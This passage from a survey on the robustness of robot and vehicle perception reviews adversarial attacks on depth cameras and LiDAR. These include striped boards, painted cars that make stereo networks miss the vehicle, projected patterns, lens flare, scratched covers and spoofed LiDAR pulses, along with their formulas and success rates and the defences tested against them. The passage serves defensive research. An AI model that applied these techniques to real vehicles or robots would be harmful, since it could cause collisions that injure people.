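The tests on the real robot involved covering its camera, shining a flashlight into it, waving a mirror in front of it and corrupting its data. The robot succeeded in all five trials under nearly every condition. The main exception was strong motion blur on stairs, where it succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s.

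The switch detected 97% of images with kinds of corruption it had seen in training and 76% of images with new kinds, with false alarms on less than 0.5% of clean images. These corruptions were large and obvious. A faint attack might not trigger the switch, and an attacker who knows the switch's parameters could optimise the attack to evade it.

REDACT, the controller that rounds its summary of the depth image, divides the image into 24 regions and ignores those whose content disagrees with the rest. Kirdwichai and colleagues compared it with a conventional network in 3,200 simulated runs per condition. The harshest conditions gave 10% of the pixels random depths, added noise with a standard deviation of 15 cm, removed 20% of the pixels in patches, or covered part of the view with a strip in 20% of the frames:

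| Controller and training | Clean | Random depths | 15 cm noise | Missing patches | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, clean images | 85.9% | 9.3% | 37.3% | 4.4% | 38.1% |
| Conventional, 15 cm noise | 88.0% | 66.3% | 86.3% | 17.3% | 41.4% |
| Conventional, strip | 88.3% | 1.9% | 25.3% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| REDACT, clean images | 96.0% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 47.6% | 65.7% |
| REDACT, missing patches | 95.8% | 75.3% | 94.5% | 95.0% | 62.4% |

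Random noise can be harmful when it is large enough, and noise of 15 cm is about 19 pixel levels on this robot's 2 m range. The linear formula suggests how much less an attacker might need. If all n pixels have the same gradient g, Gaussian noise with standard deviation s changes a command by about sg√n, and an attack changes it by εgn, so the two match when ε = s/√n. The robot's resized depth image has about 5,000 pixels, so ε is about 2 mm. This is a lower estimate because it assumes equal gradients, and a real attack would probably need more. The estimate has not been tested on this controller.

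REDACT's method of ignoring regions may not help against an attack that alters the whole image. The method helped against the strip, but it detected 15 cm noise no better than guessing because the noise affected every region in a similar way, as such an attack could. REDACT's success under noise came from its image network, since it did just as well when it wasn't rejecting regions.

The conventional controllers also failed when the depth readings were correct. In tests on a real Go2, Kirdwichai and colleagues placed cardboard pillars beside the hurdles without blocking the robot's path. Two earlier controllers completed none of five trials each, though they had cleared the same hurdles without pillars in nine of ten trials. REDACT completed all five. A robot that fails on an altered image may therefore have a policy that handles unfamiliar scenes poorly, even if the error in distance was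 small enough for the task.

### What training can guarantee

Training on random faults prepares a policy for those faults, but the benefit may not carry over to others. The conventional network trained on strips handled strips well, but its success with random depths fell from 9.3% to 1.9%. Broader training can also reduce normal performance. 3D Diffuser Actor lost 16 percentage points on clean images after training on corrupted ones, although results varied considerably between training runs.

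Adversarial training attacks the policy as it learns, instead of exposing it to random faults. In the humanoid study, the robot walks using an elevation map of 121 ground heights within a 1 m square, which it builds from LiDAR data. The attacker can scale or shift the map, alter the joint and body readings, and change the robot's actions and motor response. Training alternates between improving the attacker and improving the robot's policy.

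Zhang, Cao and colleagues gave random disturbances and the learned attack the same limits, and measured these success rates:

| Training | Random disturbances | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Learned attack | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Good performance under random disturbances did not predict performance under attack. But the attacker controlled much more than the map, so the failures cannot be attributed to false heights alone. The map has only 121 heights, so the linear formula gives an attack on it an advantage of about 19 over noise, much less than for a full depth image.

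The 95.7% result also may not hold against other attackers. The paper does not report a test against a new attacker trained to beat the finished policy, which might find weaknesses the original attacker missed. It gives no numerical limits for the disturbances either, so readers cannot convert the result into an ε or a distance in centimetres.

Adversarial training helped the real robot in ordinary conditions. In 20 trials per terrain, the robot succeeded 85% of the time on stairs and 90% on slopes, compared with 45% and 55% using a policy trained on random disturbances. This is a good reason to use the method even if nobody expects an attack.

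### What a certified bound can guarantee

A certificate is a mathematical proof that performance stays above some level under every attack within a limit. The usual way to obtain one is smoothing, in which the robot adds random noise to its observations before the policy uses them. An attacker then cannot control exactly what the policy receives, and a small change to the observations can alter the average result only slightly.

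*CROP* (2021) uses smoothing to derive lower bounds on a policy's total reward under attacks with an L2 limit. One method bounds how quickly the average reward can change as the observations change. Another bounds a chosen percentile of the rewards, which is more informative when the average is good but some runs are bad. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also bounds the average total reward, with one limit on all the changes in a run combined, so a longer run leaves less of the budget for each image.

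For smoothing with normal noise, a standard bound on the success rate is

success under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/s)

Here p is the success rate with the added noise and no attack, s is the noise's standard deviation, R is the L2 norm of all the attacker's changes in the run, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

REDACT succeeded in 93% of runs with 15 cm noise. If a robot added that noise on purpose and 93% were its exact success rate, the bound would guarantee a success rate of at least 68% against any attack with an R of 15 cm. This example only illustrates the scale, because Kirdwichai and colleagues did not design or test REDACT as a certified system.

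That budget is very small when spread over many pixels. It allows the depth of one pixel to change by 15 cm in one image, but if all of the roughly 6,000 pixels change equally, each can change by only 1.9 mm. Over 100 images, or ten seconds at the camera's rate, the limit is 0.19 mm per pixel, which is less than the 1 mm step of a typical depth image.

An ε of 1/255 over this robot's 2 m range would be 7.8 mm. If an attacker used all of it for 100 images, R would be about 6 m, or 40 times the noise, and the guaranteed success rate would be practically zero. The robot might still succeed, but the proof would no longer guarantee it. Adding more noise would extend the guarantee, but the robot would have to walk using even worse depth images.

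*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends certificates to measures that give bad runs more weight than an average does. This suits robots, because one crash can matter more than many slightly slow runs. Its bounds cover L1, L2 and similar norms but not the maximum norm, so a budget of ε per pixel needs converting first, as in the example above. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher guaranteed performance, especially at large budgets, but too much caution lowered it again.

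## Attacks made in the scene or on the sensor's signal

Certified bounds, like most of the attacks described so far, assume the attacker can edit the robot's data. An attacker without that access has to change what the sensor measures, for instance by putting up a printed pattern or shining light into a lens. They cannot choose the value of each pixel, so a limit on how much each pixel can change may not accurately reflect what they can do.

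### Whether the attacker must control every pixel

Jung and colleagues offer no experiment to support their objection that attacks on depth images need precise changes to too many pixels. Their own basic attack also requires the attacker to know the depth image, which they assume can be estimated from the drone's position and heading.

A program inside a drone's data stream that can alter one value of the depth image can alter all 32,768 by adding one array to another. The hard parts are breaking into the software and computing the change quickly enough. Jung and colleagues mention two earlier attacks on vehicles that assume this kind of access, the first to the vehicle's networks and the second to all of its sensor inputs.

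An outside attacker may not need to shift thousands of individual depth readings by a chosen few centimetres, which nobody can do from across a street. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) attacked stereo cameras with a striped board that covers about 23,000 pixels of a driving camera's image from 5 m away. The attacker chooses one printed pattern, which causes the stereo software to compute the wrong distances.

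### How a repeating pattern misleads a stereo camera

If a surface has a repeating pattern, a point in a stereo camera's first image matches several positions in the second about equally well. If the true disparity is d and the pattern repeats every s pixels, the software finds plausible matches at d + ns for any whole number n.

For a flat board facing the camera, this leads to a simple rule. Let w be the width of one repeat on the board, B the baseline, f the focal length in pixels and z the true distance. One repeat covers f·w/z pixels and the true disparity is f·B/z, so a match that is off by n repeats gives the distance

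z' = z·B / (B + n·w)

If a board 3 m away carries a pattern that repeats every 2 cm, a camera with a 5 cm baseline could place it at 2.1 m, 5 m or 15 m. The error depends on the width of the repeats relative to the baseline, and it grows in proportion to the distance. The pattern needs enough contrast for the camera to detect it, but extra contrast does not change the board's apparent distance, so the formula for the error has no term equivalent to epsilon.

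The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes experiments by a team led by Sara Rampazzi, with two universities in Japan. The team tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and found the same weakness in all of them. In one test, projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car made part of the car appear close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place could be enough. The university gives no error figures, and the team will present the full study in November.

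Rampazzi points out that this can happen without an attacker, for example at a striped fence. A budget measured on a plain wall would therefore be too small for such a fence, as it would be for the glass door in the section on sensor error.

The team also developed two defences. For conventional algorithms, they changed the software to recognise repeated patterns and stop the system from selecting a wrong distance. They modified AI models to respond differently to such patterns, instead of training them on more examples. They tested the approach in simulation and on a real vehicle, but again published no figures.

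A defence of this kind has to replace the wrong distance with something. If the software marks the pixels as missing, the attacker can no longer change the obstacle's apparent distance but can still make part of the depth image unusable. A robot that treats missing readings as free space could then hit the obstacle.

### A board that vanishes

The formula gives the possible wrong distances but doesn't predict which one the software will output. Xing and colleagues found that RAFT-Stereo, a neural network that refines its disparity estimate in several passes, usually estimates the correct distance when a small patch only repeats a texture. They tested this by pasting patches into KITTI driving scenes at known distances and varying the gaps between the repeated textures.

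| Gaps between repeated textures | Patch at 7 m appears at | Patch farther away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 m | Close to the true distance |
| Horizontal | 7.2 m | About 24 m instead of 20 m |
| Vertical | 12.7 m | About 30 m instead of 20 m |
| Both, forming a grid | 14.1 m | Over 40 m instead of 23 m |

The gaps had less effect close to the camera, where missing an obstacle is most dangerous. Xing and colleagues therefore optimised the texture and the gaps together, for a board of 0.89 by 1.26 m placed 5 m from the camera. The optimisation rewarded large disparity errors and penalised intermediate shades and fine noise, which produced crisp stripes. Removing the penalty on intermediate shades made the attack much weaker. The bolder pattern therefore worked better, whereas an attacker on photographs usually gives up some strength to make a pattern less visible.

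Xing and colleagues tested the board digitally on 40 pairs of KITTI images and counted the pixels that each network placed much farther away than the board was. The share was 97% for DeepPruner, 92% for STTR and 55% for PSMNet. A plain grid, with an optimised texture but fixed gaps, reached 55% on DeepPruner but only 5% on STTR and 3% on PSMNet. Two older attacks reached no more than about 8% on any network, but they acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because the older attacks were designed to alter the whole image.

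Unlike these shares, the average disparity error can be used to estimate the error in metres. For STTR it was 69 pixels. A surface 5 m from KITTI's cameras has a true disparity of about 78 pixels, so if nearly all the errors reduced the disparity, the network placed the board 40 to 50 m away. Over a 100 m depth range, that is a change of roughly 100 pixel levels. A uniform ε would have to allow that change across the whole image, although the board covers only 5% of the view.

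The physical evidence is weaker than the digital evidence. Xing and colleagues photographed the printed board with a phone that they moved by hand between the left and right pictures. The networks still placed the board too far away, but the errors were smaller than in the digital tests. The team attributes the smaller errors to changes in lighting and imprecise positioning. They also tested the board on an Intel RealSense D435i at different angles and distances. The depth images show clear disturbances, but the team gives no error figures. They tested no defences, and warn that this may make the attack look more dangerous than it is.

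Distance and lighting both limit attacks that place a pattern in the scene. A board that covers about 23,000 pixels at 5 m covers only 1,300 at 21 m, because its share of the view falls with the square of the distance. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) presents PatchHunter, an attack that does not optimise individual pixels, and tests it in simulation and on a vehicle with industrial stereo cameras. Even in conditions such as low light, PatchHunter could cause wrong disparities in more than 40% of pixels, while attacks optimised pixel by pixel had almost no effect. A pattern that depends on exact pixel values is easily lost when the light changes, so success against a digital image is weak evidence that an attack will work on a street.

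### A painted car that blends into the road

An attacker in the scene also has to fool both cameras with the same object, rather than editing each image separately. When an attacker paints a car, each painted point appears in the left and right images at positions that depend on the car's shape and distance.

In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) replaced the car in each of a set of KITTI scenes with a 3D model, which they rendered from the position of each camera. They then adjusted the model's paint until a stereo network gave the car the same depth as its surroundings. They treated the upper and lower parts of the car separately, because the road near the wheels is much closer than the background behind the roof. They also varied the lighting at random and added noise to imitate rain and fog, which made the result less dependent on one scene.

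They tested the paint on five stereo networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and measured how much of the car still stood out from its surroundings in the depth map. They also passed the results to Apollo, an open-source driving system, and counted collisions. The ranges cover the five networks:

| Surface of the car | Pixels that still stand out | Runs that end in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 57–79% | 0% |
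| Random texture | 58–79% | 0% |
| Two earlier patch attacks | 41–61% | 4–17% |
| Optimised paint | 6–8% | 62–76% |

The random texture caused no collisions, so an unusual appearance alone does not explain the result. A pixel counts as standing out if its depth differs from its surroundings by more than 20 (the paper gives no unit). By this measure, at least a fifth of an ordinary car does not stand out, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages.

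When Zhao and colleagues ignored the geometry and rendered the car from the left camera's position for both images, the attack failed, and 67% of the car's pixels still stood out, about the same as with ordinary paint. Restricting the colours to those a printer can reproduce and smoothing the pattern raised the share only from 4.9% to 5.8%. The attacker did not need to know the exact network, since paint optimised for PSMNet left 9% of the car standing out for GA-Net and 13% for RAFT-Stereo.

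In a physical test, the researchers applied the pattern to a 1:30 model car and took 300 stereo pairs with two phones. The share of pixels that stood out fell from 40–56% with ordinary paint to 7–10%, depending on the time of day, angle and distance. This supports the claim that the pattern still works when printed. It is less certain that the test represents a full-size car, because reproducing KITTI's geometry at that scale would require lenses about 1.8 cm apart, which is hard to arrange with two large phones.

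### Visible in the scene or visible in the depth map

Zhao and colleagues describe their attack as stealthy, meaning that it is hard to notice in the depth map, though a driver behind the car would see the strange paint. Earlier attacks pushed a car's measured depth towards infinity, which left a car-shaped hole in the depth map. The new paint gives the car the depth of the road and background beside it, so the outline disappears as well.

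| Attack | What a bystander can see | What appears in the depth map |
|---|---|---|
| Altered data stream | Nothing | Speckle or shifted surfaces |
| Striped board | The board | A board-shaped region much too far away |
| Painted car | The paint | Road and background in place of the car |
| Projected checkerboard | A pattern of light on the car | Part of the car too close |
| Scratched lens cover | A scratch, from close up | A false surface near the camera |
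| False LiDAR pulses | Usually nothing, as the light is infrared | Points where there is no surface |

The result of an observer test therefore depends on which picture the participants see. They might accept the painted car as normal in a depth map but would reject it at once in a photograph. Looking for speckle, which could expose an FGSM pattern, would also fail because the false road surface is smooth. Comparing the depth map with a colour image is more promising, because another program may still recognise the car in the colour image.

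That comparison assumes that both sensors receive light from the same scene. Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) got around this assumption with SynthIR, an attack on software that decides whether a photograph shows a real scene or another picture, such as a print or a screen. Some of this software uses an infrared depth sensor to check that the scene has a realistic shape. SynthIR uses an optical filter that separates light by colour, so the colour camera receives one view and the infrared sensor another. In the portrait tests, the camera recorded an image of a person while the depth sensor measured a physical object of a suitable shape, in some cases made of cardboard.

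The depth readings in this attack can be perfectly accurate, but they describe a real object other than the person in the picture, so no limit on depth error, however strict, would exclude the attack. The attack also worked on video with several frames, so checking for consistency over time was not enough.

As a defence, Ishizue and colleagues used a dual-pixel image sensor, which is already common in phones. It records a colour picture and a stereo pair in the same band of light, so the attacker cannot present a different view for each measurement. The software estimates depth from the stereo pair and compares it with the picture. In their tests, this method detected every recaptured image and rejected no genuine ones. The evidence applies only indirectly to robots. A moving robot would see the filter from changing angles, which should make the attack much harder to maintain.

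### Light aimed at the lens

Light can create false depth without any printed pattern. *DoubleStar* (2022) combines lens flare with errors in stereo matching to make a camera detect an obstacle that does not exist. If a bright spot appears in each image, the software may treat the two spots as one object. A camera with a focal length of 600 pixels and a baseline of 5 cm would calculate a distance of 1 m for spots 30 pixels apart. The false distance depends on the positions of the spots, which only need to be bright enough for the software to match them.

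That minimum brightness depends on the ambient light. A 3,000-lumen projector casting a pattern like the one in the Florida test onto 3 m² of a car would add about 1,000 lux. Cloudy daylight is around 10,000 lux and direct sunlight around 100,000 lux, so the bright squares would be only about 10% or 1% brighter than the dark ones. The same projector would have a much larger effect at night.

A scratched lens cover scatters light already in the scene, so the attack needs no light source. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* tests three defences against this attack. Flare-removal software reduced the depth error but risked erasing real parts of the scene. General image enhancement left some of the effect and sometimes amplified it. Adversarial training helped only until the attacker optimised a new scratch against the retrained model. The study concludes that a good defence probably has to inspect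 the lens itself, because checking the depth output is not enough.

### False LiDAR points

An attacker who uses light to create false points in a LiDAR scan is limited by the number of points, the angle they cover, and the power and timing of the light. A scanning LiDAR points in one direction at a time, so light from a single source usually reaches its detector only while it faces roughly toward that source, which restricts the false points to a sector of the view.

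The number of false points an attacker needs depends on what they want to imitate. Suppose a LiDAR measures every 0.2° horizontally and every 0.4° vertically. The back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high produces about 1,100 points at 10 m but only about 44 at 50 m. An attacker who can create 100 false points could therefore imitate the car at 50 m but not at 10 m. Falsifying 12% of the beams in a 40° sector, as in the driving-controller test in the section on sensor error, would take 24 points in a single row of this example LiDAR.

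The maximum norm does not depend on how many pixels change, so it assigns the same size to a single false point and to a ring of such points. The software may filter out the single point as a speck, but the ring looks like a wall around the robot.

Optical power mainly determines whether a false point registers. If the LiDAR keeps the strongest return, the false pulse has to be stronger than the true echo. A wall's echo has about a sixteenth as much power at 20 m as at 5 m, so a pulse too weak to replace the nearer reading may replace the farther one. The pulse's timing sets the false distance. A pulse that arrives 67 nanoseconds before the true echo makes the wall appear 10 m too close, but the attacker can send it only if they can predict when the LiDAR will fire.

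Hallyburton (2022), in *Objects in Driverless Car Sensors may be Closer Than They Appear*, reports that a popular protection against simple LiDAR attacks works at short range but remains vulnerable farther away. A distant car produces few genuine points, so software has less to compare with the false ones. Researchers at Duke University could make a vehicle's sensors place a nearby object closer or farther than it was. A camera helps only partly, because it can confirm that a car is in a given direction but measures its distance less well, so false points in front of or behind a real car may agree with the picture.

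Checking the light itself, as the pulse-marking chip in the section on monitoring software does, does not depend on how plausible the false object looks. But marking pulses does not protect against a scratched lens or a painted car, because the sensor still receives genuine light from the scene.
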